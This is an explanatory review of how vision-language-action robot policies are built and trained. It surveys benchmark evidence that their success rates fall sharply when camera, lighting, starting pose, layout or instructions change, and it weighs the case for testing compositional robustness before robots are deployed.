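# Brittle robot agents: safety gaps in embodied AI and the case for testing compositional robustness before deployment

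## How general-purpose robots are built, and the argument about testing them

A general-purpose robot can carry out many different physical tasks on request, in rooms not arranged for it. Few are at work yet. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, count around 5 million industrial robots in use, most of which repeat a single job such as spray-painting cars. Humanoids are far rarer. Manufacturers shipped about 2,500 in 2024, and one projection for 2026 is around 82,000. According to the same article, the more versatile robots "remain glitchy".

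Interest in general-purpose robots comes from a change in their software. Engineers used to write separate modules for perceiving a scene, planning a path and controlling the motors, and tuned them for a narrow job. Developers now train large neural networks that turn an ordinary sentence such as "tidy the kitchen" into movements. *The Case for Physical AI Safety*, a 2026 white paper from a new nonprofit, the Physical AI Safety Institute (PAISI), reports that companies have raised more than $18.7 billion to build such models.

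An embodied agent is an AI system that senses the physical world and acts in it through a body, such as an arm, a wheeled base or a humanoid. The agent's policy is the learned function that turns its instructions and what it senses into movements.

### From camera image to motor command

In one widespread design, a vision-language-action model (VLA) controls the robot. It takes a camera image and an instruction, such as "put the cup in the sink," and outputs robot actions. Developers build a VLA by starting with a vision-language model, which has learned from web data to answer questions about pictures, and training it further to output actions. *OpenVLA* (2024) describes an open VLA with 7 billion parameters that many later projects have built on.

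The software cuts the camera's 224-by-224-pixel picture into 256 patches. Two vision networks turn each patch into a list of numbers, one contributing mostly fine spatial detail and the other mostly information about what kind of thing the patch shows. A small third network, the projector, converts these lists into the form a language model uses for words. The language model then receives the patches and the words "put the cup in the sink" as a single sequence.

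A language model outputs text, so it has to be adapted to produce the numbers that control a robot's motors. OpenVLA describes each small movement with seven numbers: three for the position of the hand, three for its orientation and one for the gripper. For each number, the developers took the range of values in the training data, excluded the most extreme 1% at either end, and divided the rest into 256 equal bins. They then replaced the 256 least-used entries in the language model's vocabulary with labels for the bins. If the remaining sideways movements ran from 2 centimetres left to 2 centimetres right, each bin would be about 0.16 millimetres wide. The model picks a label for each of the seven numbers the same way it would pick the next word of a sentence. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), which reports trials on a UR5 industrial arm, describes this method as turning robot control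 into a language modelling problem.

Ordinary software converts the seven labels back into numbers, and the arm moves a little. The camera then takes another picture and the cycle repeats. On a high-end consumer graphics card this happens about six times a second, so a twenty-second task takes about 120 cycles. No separate module locates the cup, plans a route or checks that the cup has reached the sink.

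Other VLAs differ mainly in how they produce their output. π0, from the company Physical Intelligence, has a dedicated movement network, called an "action expert", attached to the vision-language model. *Embodied Operators and Benchmarking* (2026) explains that the expert produces continuous values by flow matching, a technique that starts from random numbers and shifts them in steps towards a plausible movement. This avoids the rounding that bins impose. These models are small compared with the large chatbots. *OpenAI-Platform* (2026) gives a range of 500 million to 7 billion parameters for the underlying vision-language models, with most between 2 and 4 billion.

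### Two other designs

Large networks are too slow to control some robots directly. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kim, Finn and Liang, 2025) reports that the original OpenVLA method produces 3 to 5 actions a second, while robots with two dexterous arms need 25 to 50 or more. One solution is to pair a slow planning model with a fast controller. The large planning model processes images of the kitchen at intervals and sends the controller a compact description of what to do next, which may be an explicit intermediate goal (hand above the cup) or a list of numbers with no plain-language meaning. The controller, a much smaller network, combines the latest description with fresh sensor data and drives the motors at a high rate. The two don't have to run in sync, so the controller may briefly follow a plan for a scene that has since changed. *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models*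 (2025) gives the example of HiRT, a hierarchical design intended to reduce delay and cope better with moving scenes. *Libra-VLA* (2026) uses a similar division, described in its title as an "asynchronous coarse-to-fine dual-system".

In the third design, a general language model calls skills from a library instead of issuing movements itself. Engineers prepare these skills beforehand. Each is a conventional program or a small learned policy for one action, such as finding an object, grasping it, going to a place or letting go. The language model receives the instruction and a description of the library, and outputs a sequence of calls such as find(cup), grasp(cup), go_to(sink), release(). Each skill returns whether it succeeded, and the model can call it again if it failed. A person can read the plan before the arm moves, which is impossible with the seven numbers a VLA outputs. However,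 the robot can do only what the library allows, and even a sound plan depends on a grasping skill that works for the particular cup and lighting.

The robustness benchmarks behind the argument about testing mostly cover VLAs, so their findings may not fully apply to the other two designs.

### Learning from demonstrations

Most of these policies learn by imitation. A person steers the robot through a task by remote control while a computer records, at each moment t, what the robot sensed (the observation oₜ) and what the person made it do (the action aₜ). The training method, behavioural cloning, then adjusts the policy π until its output is close to the human's action. For a task T it minimises the average over all demonstrations of

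Σₜ L( π(o₀ … oₜ ; T), aₜ )

where L measures the distance between the two actions. The formula contains no term for finishing the task and none for avoiding damage. Both enter only through the example that the human operators set. Some developers add a later stage of reinforcement learning, in which the policy practises and its successes count as reward.

Training has two phases. OpenVLA's developers first trained it on 970,000 demonstrations from many kinds of robot, going through them 27 times, which took 64 data-centre graphics chips 14 days. The second phase, fine-tuning, is a shorter round of training on a particular robot and task. It needs far fewer demonstrations, 10 to 150 per robot according to the survey. Kim and colleagues used 20 to teach a two-armed robot to fold a pair of shorts and 300 to teach it to put a named vegetable into a pot.

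Most recent policies also output movements in action chunks, short sequences that the robot carries out before it consults the model again. The original OpenVLA took about 0.24 seconds to generate a single step, so a chunk of eight would have taken nearly two seconds. Kim and colleagues changed the model to output all the numbers in a chunk at once, which cut the time for eight steps to 0.07 seconds. Together, chunking and simultaneous output raised the model's average success rate on a standard benchmark from 76.5% to 90.2%. However, the robot does not react to what it sees while it carries out a chunk. The two-armed robot used chunks of 25 steps at 25 steps a second, so if somebody moves the cup just after a chunk begins, the arms keep moving towards its old position for up to a second.

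### How a benchmark produces a success rate

LIBERO is a simulated benchmark of tabletop tasks for a robot arm. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *LIBERO*, published 130 tasks with 50 human demonstrations each to study how a robot can learn one task after another without forgetting the earlier ones. Most developers now use the benchmark for a simpler test. They fine-tune a policy on the demonstrations for four suites of ten tasks, then count how often it succeeds on those same tasks. The suites vary the layout (Spatial), the objects (Object), the goal (Goal) and the length of the task (Long).

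Each task has a list of conditions on the final state of the simulated world, such as In(A, B) or Open(X), and a run succeeds when all of them hold. For the cup, the condition would be In(cup, sink). The success rate is the fraction of attempts that succeed. An arm that stops above the table scores zero, and so does one that knocks a glass onto the floor and never gets the cup to the sink. An arm that breaks the glass but still puts the cup in the sink scores one, unless the task includes a condition about the glass.

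*RoboSeed* (2026) reports results for one current model, with 50 attempts at each of ten tasks in every suite, or 500 runs per suite. The model succeeded in 487 runs on Spatial, 500 on Object, 488 on Goal and 460 on Long, for a total of 1,935 out of 2,000, or 96.75%. If the runs were independent, the margin of error from chance alone would be about 0.8 percentage points either way.

That margin accounts only for chance variation under the benchmark's own conditions. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) describes LIBERO as a "de facto standard" on which a growing number of systems score close to the maximum, and points out that the test conditions closely resemble the training conditions. *Libra-VLA* likewise calls the setting relatively clean and idealized. The common practice of testing several saved versions of a model and reporting the best can inflate scores a little further. Kim and colleagues did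 this for each of their models, including their complete method, which reached 97.1%. A high score on LIBERO is good evidence that a policy has learned the tasks as demonstrated, but it doesn't show whether the policy would still work if someone knocked a camera sideways. Changing even one such condition can greatly reduce success rates.

### The argument for testing first

Several groups of authors have drawn conclusions from this gap between familiar and unfamiliar conditions. Together, their claims form an argument about releasing robots among people, though no author cited here states all six of its premises.

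1. Present embodied agents often fail when conditions differ from those of their training.
2. Real settings change several conditions at once, and the result cannot be read off tests that change one condition at a time.
3. Some of these failures can hurt people.
4. Safeguards outside the policy, such as emergency stops, speed limits and monitoring software, do not catch all of them.
5. Tests before release can measure the problem well enough to guide a decision.
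6. Testing first is worth its cost and delay.

Therefore, evaluation of compositional robustness should precede deployment.

Compositional robustness is the ability to keep performing a task when several conditions change together. In the kitchen, for example, it is evening, a knock has tilted the camera slightly, and the cup is on the wrong side of the tap. Suppose a policy succeeds 90% of the time when only the light changes and 80% of the time when only the camera is tilted. If the two changes acted independently, we would expect it to succeed about 72% of the time with both. Under the second premise, nobody may rely on that figure without testing the combination. Compositional generalization usually means the ability to do a new task by recombining skills or concepts learned separately, though some researchers also use the term for robustness to combined changes.

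A critic can reject any of the premises, but the consequences differ. Someone who rejects the second can still favour tests before release, but would accept a much shorter list of single changes. If the fourth is false, a brittle policy inside a well-protected machine is mainly a nuisance to its owner. The fifth matters most in practice, because a compulsory test that does not predict behaviour in use would cost money and give false reassurance.

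The first two premises come from researchers who build benchmarks. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) made controlled changes to LIBERO's conditions and reported "consistent brittleness beneath apparent competence". After testing pairs of changes, they concluded that "generalization is intrinsically non-decomposable", which is close to the strongest form of the second premise. They ask other researchers for "evaluation practices that assess reliability under realistic variation". *LIBERO-Pro2.0* treats robustness to such shifts as "essential for deployment" and includes the effect of compound shifts among its research questions.

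Rachman and colleagues give the plainest illustration of harm. A robot that acts as intended 99% of the time and makes 10,000 movements a day still makes 100 mistakes daily, which could be costly in a factory and deadly in a hospital. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a thesis, describes failures in use as "costly, difficult to diagnose, and often irreversible", and says they can be hard to detect in time to intervene. That lends support to the third and fourth premises. However, the thesis focuses on keeping robots reliable during operation, and a reader could take it as a case for better safeguards instead of earlier tests.

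Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) argue that the law should require robots to be tested before release. Their position paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, is titled *Emerging Risks from Embodied AI Require Urgent Policy Action* and recommends "mandatory testing and certification schemes". A longer version, *Embodied AI* (2025), which adds Luciano Floridi as an author, warns of "significant scope for accidental physical harm" if the world a robot meets does not closely match its training data. They want national bodies to require that these systems "pass safety evaluations and are certified for public use", with stricter tests for an autonomous limousine than for a children's toy. They also want the rules limited enough to leave room for useful innovation. Existing law already imposes some of these duties, but they consider it insufficient.

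Their proposal is broader than the conclusion above. It includes evaluations of everything from the gap between simulation and reality to cybersecurity and hardware durability, so tests under several simultaneous changes would be one part of it. They also acknowledge a difficulty with the fifth premise. They write that few reliable benchmarks for embodied systems exist, and that changeable real-world settings make it hard to assess safety with the repeatable, exhaustive tests of classical engineering. *RoboArena* (2025) reports a similar difficulty in research, where conventional evaluation is cumbersome to extend across the many tasks and places in which a general-purpose policy might work. It proposes a network of evaluators in different places who compare pairs of policies on real robots.

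PAISI's white paper supports the argument less clearly than its title suggests. It lists "accidental physical harm due to lack of robustness" among the risks and notes that a failed task may mean a frozen arm, a broken object or a collision with a person. PAISI then sets ordinary task failures aside, reasoning that nobody will buy such a robot until its maker has dealt with them. It worries instead about models that do very well in evaluations and cause unexpected harm afterwards. It asks for research into how to interpret, align and control these models, but not for mandatory testing. An advocate of the six premises can cite PAISI's concern to support the first, but it also counts against the fifth, because the robots PAISI fears would have passed their tests.

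## How far performance falls when one condition changes

No robot works in exactly the conditions it was trained in. To judge the premise that current embodied agents often fail when conditions differ, a reader needs a way to measure how much conditions have changed and how much less often the robot succeeds as a result.

### Defining distribution shift and brittleness

Let o be what the sensors report, q the state of the robot's own body, such as its joint angles, and ℓ the instruction. Some combinations of the three are common in the training data and others never occur. Let P_train(o, q, ℓ) be the probability of each combination in training, and P_use(o, q, ℓ) its probability once the robot is at work. Distribution shift means that

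P_train(o, q, ℓ) ≠ P_use(o, q, ℓ)

This is nearly always true, since no two kitchens look alike. The important quantity is the loss of success. If S(P) is the policy's success rate under conditions P, and φ is a change to those conditions, such as moving the camera, then

drop = S(P) − S(φ(P))

A policy is brittle under φ if the drop in performance is large and the change leaves the task as feasible as before. The goal and the test for success must also stay the same, and *LIBERO-Pro2.0* includes this requirement in its definition of a shift.

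Researchers have not agreed on how large a drop has to be to count as brittleness, and percentage points can mislead because they ignore the starting success rate. Of the 17 policies in *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, π0 had the smallest drop under changes made before a run, 25.1 points. But it started at only 63.8%, so it lost about two fifths of its successes. MolmoAct2 dropped 26.0 points from 97.2%, losing just over a quarter of its successes.

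### Other reasons for failure

If a policy already fails at a task in its training conditions, its failures after the camera is moved don't show the effect of moving the camera. In *RoboCasa-Shift*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) therefore first checked that policies could do the tasks under unchanged conditions. Of 16 long household tasks that NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5 policy had been trained on, they kept the four it completed at least 12 times in 20. Two other policies succeeded 1 and 2 times in 40 attempts, so the researchers did not test them further.

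A robot's performance can also vary at random, even when nobody deliberately changes the conditions. Many policies use random numbers to generate movements, so the same starting point can lead to different runs, and ordinary variation between attempts adds to this. GR00T N1.5 succeeded in all of its first ten attempts to rinse a sink basin but in only four of the next ten, with no deliberate change between them. If a researcher had moved the camera between the two batches, they might have blamed the drop on the camera. Wang and colleagues therefore ran their tests in pairs, with the same scene, starting state and random seed, and a single difference between the two runs.

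Deliberate attacks need separate treatment because an attacker searches for the change that does the most damage, such as a printed pattern that makes the gripper miss a mug. Brittleness concerns changes that occur without anyone wanting the robot to fail. The benchmarks in this section sample such changes from a predefined list, so a good average score is no evidence that a robot can resist an attacker.

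### Three hard cases

Suppose someone moves a lamp from the left of the sink to the right. The shadows and highlights move, but the cup, the sink and the instruction stay the same. The task is as feasible as before, so a large drop in performance would count as brittleness. If the lamp now stands in the arm's path, however, the robot also needs a different route, and a failure could come from either the changed lighting or the need to reroute. If the demonstrations already covered lamps in many positions, the new position hardly differs from the training conditions.

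Swapping two objects is harder to classify because it can change the task itself. When the cup and a plate trade places, "put the cup in the sink" still refers to the same cup, and a robot that reaches for the cup's old position is brittle. But one LIBERO task asks for the black bowl next to the cookie box. If the cookie box trades places with something across the table, that phrase may refer to a different bowl or to none. Fei and colleagues avoided this problem in LIBERO-Plus by moving target objects only in ways that preserve the relations in the instruction.

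A knock that turns the camera by two degrees shifts positions in its view by about 3.5 centimetres at a distance of one metre, which is enough to miss a cup's handle if the policy reads positions straight from the image. Wang and colleagues tested offsets of up to two degrees in the external camera, leaving the robot's wrist camera alone, and found no change in the success rate. Of 80 pairs of runs, four went from success to failure and four from failure to success. By the definition above, this is a shift without brittleness, but with so few pairs, the test could have missed a real loss of up to about seven percentage points. The result also means that single runs can be unpredictable even when the average is stable, which matters to a person standing next to the robot.

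### Seven factors in LIBERO-Plus

LIBERO-Plus supplies most of the evidence on single changes. Software takes the 40 standard LIBERO tasks and varies one of seven factors:

- Camera: up to twice as far from the scene, 15 to 75 degrees around it, or turned by 2 to 10 degrees.
- Starting pose: random changes to the arm's joint positions of 0.1 to 0.5, or about 6 to 29 degrees if the unit is the radian, as is usual in simulators.
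- Instruction: rewording by a language model, for example with irrelevant detail.
- Lighting: colour, direction, highlights and shadows.
- Background: new textures for walls, floors and tabletops, from a collection of 950.
- Sensor noise: several kinds of blur, and fog.
- Layout: extra objects, or a different position for the target object.

The software generated 14,000 candidate tasks. Fei and colleagues ran existing models on them, removed those that all or a large majority of the models solved, and balanced the rest, leaving 10,030 tasks in the final benchmark. This selection makes the benchmark harder than a random sample of the same changes would be.

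The success rates below, in per cent, are for five of the ten models in their analysis, which apparently comes from the round of tests before the selection. OpenVLA-OFT is Kim and colleagues' faster version of OpenVLA. π0-FAST is a variant of π0 that outputs compressed action labels, and UniVLA is another model with a 7-billion-parameter base.

| Model | No change | Camera | Starting pose | Instruction | Lighting | Background | Noise | Layout |
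|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 26.8 | 4.4 | 25.3 | 19.3 | 31.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 76.7 | 77.1 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 79.4 | 70.4 |
| π0-FAST | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 63.3 | 73.0 | 67.7 | 75.8 | 70.3 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 | 59.1 | 80.0 | 25.3 | 34.3 |

Across all ten models, performance fell by an average of 62 points when the camera changed and 60 when the starting pose changed. It fell by 40 points with sensor noise, about 30 each with changes in lighting and layout, 25 with reworded instructions and 23 with new backgrounds. Five of the ten models are OpenVLA or descend from it, so these averages describe one family of models more than the field. The modest loss from rewording doesn't show that all the models handle new wording well, because some of them largely ignored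 their instructions.

The camera column combines very different changes. Some move the camera as far as 75 degrees around the table, more than an accidental knock would, though Fei and colleagues call their perturbations "modest". *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) reports three kinds of camera change separately for a policy with ordinary training, which succeeded 91.1% of the time from the usual viewpoint. Success fell to 1.1% with the camera farther away and 13.2% with the camera around to the side. Turning the camera by 2 to 10 degrees, the closest match to an accidental knock, reduced success to 45.7%.

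The results for π0 need particular caution. *ΔWAM* (2026) lists its original LIBERO-Plus results alongside a rerun on the same final benchmark. With a changed camera, π0 scored 13.8% originally and 61.0% in the rerun. With a changed starting pose, it scored 6.0% and 40.8%. The rerun still found a large drop from 91.3%, but the 47-point gap between the two camera results is larger than many of the effects the benchmark measures.

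Most of the altered tasks were still feasible. For every factor except layout, at least one model has now succeeded on more than 90% of the tasks in the final benchmark, and for layout the best result is 85.7%. Most of the failures in the table are therefore failures of the policy.

### Training on varied conditions

Uniform training data seems to explain only part of this brittleness. Fei and colleagues replayed the movements from LIBERO's demonstrations in altered simulated scenes and kept the runs that still succeeded. They then trained OpenVLA-OFT further on these more than 20,000 varied trajectories. On the final benchmark, its success rate with changed cameras rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, and its overall score rose from 67.9% to 79.5%. With changed starting poses, its success rate rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%.

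Fei and colleagues left changed starting poses out of the new training data because their automatic method could not produce reliable trajectories for them. The 30.3% therefore indicates that training on six kinds of variation gave little protection against a seventh. It does not show whether more data that included changed starting poses would help. The camera result also has a caveat, since the camera angles in the new training data differed by only 5 degrees from those in the test.

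*LIBERO-Pro2.0* independently tests the retrained model, as one of 17 policies, under its own set of changes. The retrained model averaged 59.2%, against 59.3% for the version without the extra data. The retraining therefore made no visible difference to the average on a related benchmark in the same simulated world, whatever it achieved on LIBERO-Plus.

The training method also affects how far performance falls. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* reports that simply adding varied camera views to training raised success under camera changes from 16.8% to 74.7%, but lowered success at the usual viewpoint from 91.1% to 78.7%. Training on paired images of the same moment from two viewpoints, with a penalty for inconsistent actions, raised success under camera changes to 87.2% without a comparable drop at the usual viewpoint.

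*LIBERO-Pro2.0* reports a smaller experiment in which π0.5, the successor to π0, was trained on ten trajectories for each of eight tasks and tested on other tasks under five kinds of change. Average success rose from 47.9% to 70.1%. More than two thirds of that gain came from tests with obstacles in the arm's path, where success rose from 19.8% to 96.3%. Under changes in camera calibration, success rose from 8.1% to 20.8%.

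### Long tasks and changes during a task

*RoboCasa-Shift*, from October 2026, covers household jobs that take longer than LIBERO's tasks: soaking a pan, rinsing a sink, stacking bowls in a cabinet and washing lettuce. GR00T N1.5 ran each job 20 times without changes and 20 times under each of twelve altered conditions, for 1,040 runs in total. It succeeded in 73.8% of the runs without changes.

Dimming the lights had almost no net effect, even at 40% of normal brightness. Blurring the images cut success to 55.0% at the mildest level, 22.5% at the next and zero at the strongest. Turning the external camera by up to 6 degrees lowered success by 18.8 points, and turning it by up to 10 degrees lowered it by 13.8, so a larger change did not always do more harm. Wang and colleagues also shifted the robot's base, as if it had parked badly. With typical errors of 10 centimetres and 10 degrees, success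 fell by 26.3 points on average, ranging from 5 points for soaking the pan to 55 for rinsing the sink.

Wang and colleagues also recorded how far each newly failing run got. Under the strongest blur, all 59 runs that would otherwise have succeeded ended before the first milestone. After camera changes, the failing runs typically completed over 40% of the tracked steps, so a robot might already be holding the pan when it fails. The study covers one policy and four tasks, and they do not claim that other models would behave the same way.

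All these changes take place before the robot starts. *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, also from October 2026, includes 20 kinds of change that begin during a run, when the robot reaches a certain point in the task. An object moves, something blocks the view, the camera feed freezes or the gripper loses its grip. The authors reviewed nearly 20,000 videos of test runs to make sure the altered tasks still made sense and were physically possible.

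Changing one condition before a run lowered success rates by 25.1 to 41.8 percentage points, depending on the policy. Changing one during a run lowered them by 16.7 to 32.5 points, with an average of 26.5. LingBot-VA, the best policy under changes during a run, fell from 98.5% to 81.8%, and OpenVLA-OFT fell from 97.1% to 64.6%. Success rates without changes poorly predicted how policies ranked under changes. FastWAM did better than π0.5 without changes, at 97.8% against 93.3%, but worse with changes during a run, at 70.1% against 73.8%.

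The effect of a change can also depend on when it happens. LingBot-VA succeeded in 6.3% of runs when the camera was moved before the run and in 60.8% when it was moved partway through. The pattern reversed for the object's container, with success in 56.7% of runs when it was moved beforehand and 29.2% when it was moved during the run. Testing only static scenes would have missed the weakness to container movement and exaggerated the weakness to camera movement.

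Pausing the robot after a change during a run raised average success by 18.9 to 28.1 points for four of five policies, perhaps because some disturbances pass by themselves. It lowered OpenVLA-OFT's average by 15.7 points. The benchmark introduced each change, so the pause could be timed to it, but a deployed robot would first have to detect that something was wrong.

### Simulation, narrow training and newer models

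There is a serious case against reading much into these numbers. Every result so far comes from a simulator, which only approximates real textures, contact and lighting. Many of the policies were fine-tuned on LIBERO's own demonstrations, which were filmed from a fixed camera position and so can't teach a network what happens when the camera moves. A commercial developer would not train a product that way. On this view, the benchmarks measure the effects of a training setup that is convenient for researchers, and better training has already begun to remove those effects.

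Recent results on LIBERO-Plus support this objection. In Fei and colleagues' original comparison, the best overall score for a model not trained on the varied data was 69.6%. *ΔWAM* reports 85.7% for π0.5, and *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports 84.6%, so the failure rate has roughly halved. *ΔWAM* also reports 87.8% for its own model, but its seven category scores average only about 83% when weighted by the number of tasks in each category.

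The gains are uneven. The table below shows success rates in per cent for five recent models, none trained on the LIBERO-Plus data. The figures for ABot-M0 come from *RoboSeed*, those for Leap-VLA from *Leap-VLA* (2026), and the rest from *ΔWAM*.

| Model | Camera | Starting pose | Lighting | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 75.4 | 77.5 | 96.9 | 94.6 |
| ABot-M0 | 65.7 | 60.8 | 94.9 | 94.1 |
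| X-VLA | 23.4 | 89.7 | 88.2 | 96.0 |
| ΔWAM | 60.9 | 96.2 | 86.8 | 94.1 |
| Leap-VLA | 77.2 | 68.4 | 53.5 | 55.6 |

Sensitivity to changes in starting pose was one of the older models' worst weaknesses. ΔWAM has nearly eliminated it on this benchmark but scores only 58.4% when the layout changes. Leap-VLA handles camera changes well and lighting changes badly, the reverse of the usual pattern. The model in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* matches good older models overall but falls to 9.8% when the camera changes.

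Robustness on one benchmark does not reliably carry over to another. *ΔWAM* also reports results on RoboTwin 2.0-Plus, which applies the same seven factors to simulated two-armed robots. When the starting pose changes, π0.5 falls from 78.4% to 27.6% on this benchmark, although it scored 77.5% under the same change on LIBERO-Plus. When the camera changes, none of the six models exceeds 45.6%, and the ΔWAM model falls from 92.2% to 19.1%. Newer models do better than older ones on LIBERO-Plus, but it is too early to say that they are no longer brittle.

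### Evidence from physical robots

Physical trials should show whether brittleness is a product of simulation, but few of them isolate one condition. *ΔWAM* does so in a small set of trials. It trained π0.5 and its own model separately on each task, then changed the colour of the light or the surface of the table, running three trials per condition and scoring progress from 0 to 1. When π0.5 had to move ingredients with a dexterous hand, its score fell from 0.73 under standard conditions to 0.53 under red light, and to 0.10 with either green light or a new tabletop.

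Lighting and background are the two factors that affect π0.5 least on LIBERO-Plus, so this simulated test may have understated its brittleness. However, three trials are very few, and the team had an interest in seeing its own model win. That model's scores stayed between 0.60 and 0.73 when it moved ingredients, but its score for wiping a board fell from 0.80 to 0.20 when the tabletop changed.

*RoboArena* provides far more data from physical robots, but under much less controlled conditions. For its paired comparisons, evaluators at seven universities chose their own scenes and instructions and did not know which policies they were running. They then ran the remaining policies on the same tasks. This produced 4,284 runs of seven policies across dozens of scenes. Other researchers had already shown that all seven policies work in new environments without further training, which is better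 than the table of LIBERO-Plus results would suggest.

*RoboArena* describes the performance of current policies as limited. It also found that a conventional evaluation, with 17 fixed tasks and 44 runs per policy, ranked the seven policies less accurately than comparisons across varied scenes did. A policy's results in one set of rooms therefore did not reliably predict even its rank elsewhere. *RoboArena* cannot measure a performance drop as defined above because it has no baseline under training conditions. The paper also acknowledges that its design makes it hard to vary one condition at a time.

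Homes matter most for this argument. Physical Intelligence developed π0.5 for use in unfamiliar homes, and its 2025 paper has "open-world generalization" in the title. Success in such homes would show that learned policies can work outside the places where they were trained. Measuring how much performance falls in a given home would still require testing the same task in familiar and unfamiliar surroundings.

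Kowshik, Venkataraman and colleagues (2026) write in *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* that current generalist policies are "not reliable zero-shot learners in new environments", meaning that they often fail without extra training there. Their remedy is a single demonstration followed by practice, during which a small additional network learns to correct the policy's movements. On a physical robot with two arms, about six hours of practice improved a brittle policy. The policy kept most of the visual robustness from its original training, but situations that required a new way of handling an object remained difficult.

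This supports the view that developers can repair brittleness after delivery, at least for a particular task. But the robot needs somewhere to practise, and a family may not want several hours of mostly failed attempts in its kitchen. In some of the simulated experiments, the policy succeeded in only 2% to 5% of its attempts when practice began.

### A narrower first premise

Most recent policies tolerate a new tabletop in simulation, and several tolerate new lighting, but many lose more than a third of their successes under at least one ordinary change. The change that causes this loss varies from model to model, and neither a high score in familiar conditions nor robustness to other changes reliably identifies it. The evidence therefore supports a more limited premise than "present embodied agents often fail when conditions differ from those of their training".

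This version is in some ways more useful than the original to an advocate of testing. If every policy had the same weakness, such as sensitivity to a moved camera, developers could fix it once or warn owners about it in the manual. Because the weaknesses differ, somebody has to look for them in each policy. The word "often" is well supported for simulated arms with narrow training. It is also plausible for physical robots with broad training, but the evidence there comes from a handful of small trials.

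## Which parts of the design cause the failures

The changes tested in LIBERO-Plus affect a robot's software at different points. Moving the camera alters the picture, rewording the request alters the text, and changing the arm's starting pose alters the path it has to take. To find the source of the failures, researchers have removed one input at a time or supplied two inputs that call for different actions.

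### Perception

Behavioural cloning trains a policy to match the demonstrator's movements, regardless of which image features it uses. If the cup stood in nearly the same spot in all 50 demonstrations, a policy that always reaches for that spot will match them well without locating the cup.

Fei and colleagues tested for this by adding irrelevant objects in some runs and moving or turning the target in others. For five models, including π0, π0-FAST and UniVLA, the added objects lowered success only slightly, while displacing the target lowered it a great deal. They concluded that the models had learned where the target usually is instead of learning to recognise it.

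That conclusion goes a little beyond the result, because a displaced cup also calls for a different reach, and a robot could locate it correctly but still lack the right movement. *Correcting Where, Preserving How* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to tell these explanations apart. Its program, ReGuide, gets the named object's position from a separate module, moves the robot's hand to a nearby pose that resembles the demonstrations, and then returns control to the unchanged policy. On tasks that recombined familiar elements, such as a known object with a new destination, this raised the success rate by up to 56.8 percentage points in simulation and 75.0 on a physical arm.

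Much of the failure therefore seems to come from where the policy moves the hand, since the policy can often finish the task once the hand is in the right place. Some of the improvement comes from ReGuide itself, which also limits the policy's later movements and sometimes completes the release. The robot also needs a module that locates the objects, which a VLA was supposed to make unnecessary.

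Fei and colleagues also replaced camera images with black frames. Success fell almost to zero when they blacked out every camera, but three models still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of runs when they blacked out only the main camera and left the wrist camera on. They attribute this to the wrist camera's close-range cues about shape and contact. The result is also consistent with memorised positions, because an arm that moves to the usual spot will bring the target into the wrist camera's view without the main camera.

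The wrist camera also helps explain why some models tolerate new lighting. Three models that had only the main camera lost between 50 and 72 points when the lighting changed. Under new lighting, a version of OpenVLA-OFT without a wrist camera succeeded in 68.2% of runs, compared with 85.8% for the standard version. When the main camera moved, the version without a wrist camera succeeded in 16.8% of runs, compared with 59.7% for the standard version. Adding a wrist camera is a fairly inexpensive way to reduce these two weaknesses, but it did not help with new starting poses, where the version without it did slightly better.

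### Language

A VLA receives an instruction along with the picture, but nothing forces its output to depend on the instruction. When Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction, its success rate on LIBERO's Object suite hardly changed.

Two later studies show when this happens. *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) removed the instruction from trained models. Across the four suites, OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded in 69.1% of runs and π0.5 in 51.7%, but π0 succeeded in only 18.5%. A blank instruction is unfamiliar input, which could account for part of any drop. *LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) avoided that problem by training a model without instructions from the start. The table gives success rates in per cent.

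| LIBERO suite | OpenVLA-OFT, normal | OpenVLA-OFT, instruction removed | Lian and colleagues' model, normal | Same design, trained without instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.6 | 83.2 | 97.8 | 90.2 |
| Object | 98.4 | 98.2 | 98.8 | 99.6 |
| Goal | 97.9 | 10.0 | 97.4 | 9.8 |
| Long | 94.5 | 85.0 | 92.0 | 86.0 |

In the Spatial, Object and Long suites, each scene goes with a single task, so the robot can identify the task from the picture alone. The ten Goal tasks share one scene. A robot that picked one of the ten at random and did it perfectly would score 10%, almost exactly what both models scored. Fei and colleagues had reported a large loss only on the Long suite and suggested that long tasks depend more on language, but the later results don't support that explanation.

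A robot that ignores its instructions would still do the task it learned for a scene when told to do a different one. Fei and colleagues tested this by changing the goal but not the scene. When the robot was told to put the butter in the basket, it picked up the alphabet soup, as it had learned to do in that scene. In another scene, it was told to fetch the tomato sauce but picked up the butter. Its success rate on the new goals was close to zero.

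Fang and colleagues built a 50-task benchmark, LIBERO-CF, on the same principle. π0.5 carried out the new instruction in 13.2% of runs and the old training task in 60.9%. For OpenVLA-OFT, the figures were 0.4% and 78.6%. When the researchers removed the old target from the scene in one group of tasks, average success across three models rose from 20% to 40%. The models could therefore do some of these tasks, but the arm went to the familiar object instead when it was present.

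These experiments explain the mild losses from rewording in LIBERO-Plus. Rewording leaves the correct action unchanged, so a policy that understands every paraphrase and a policy that ignores language will both keep their scores. Distinguishing them requires an instruction that calls for a different action. Fei and colleagues thought it unlikely that the models were picking out keywords, because some rewrites replaced the keywords (a plate became a "flat surface used for holding food") with almost no loss.

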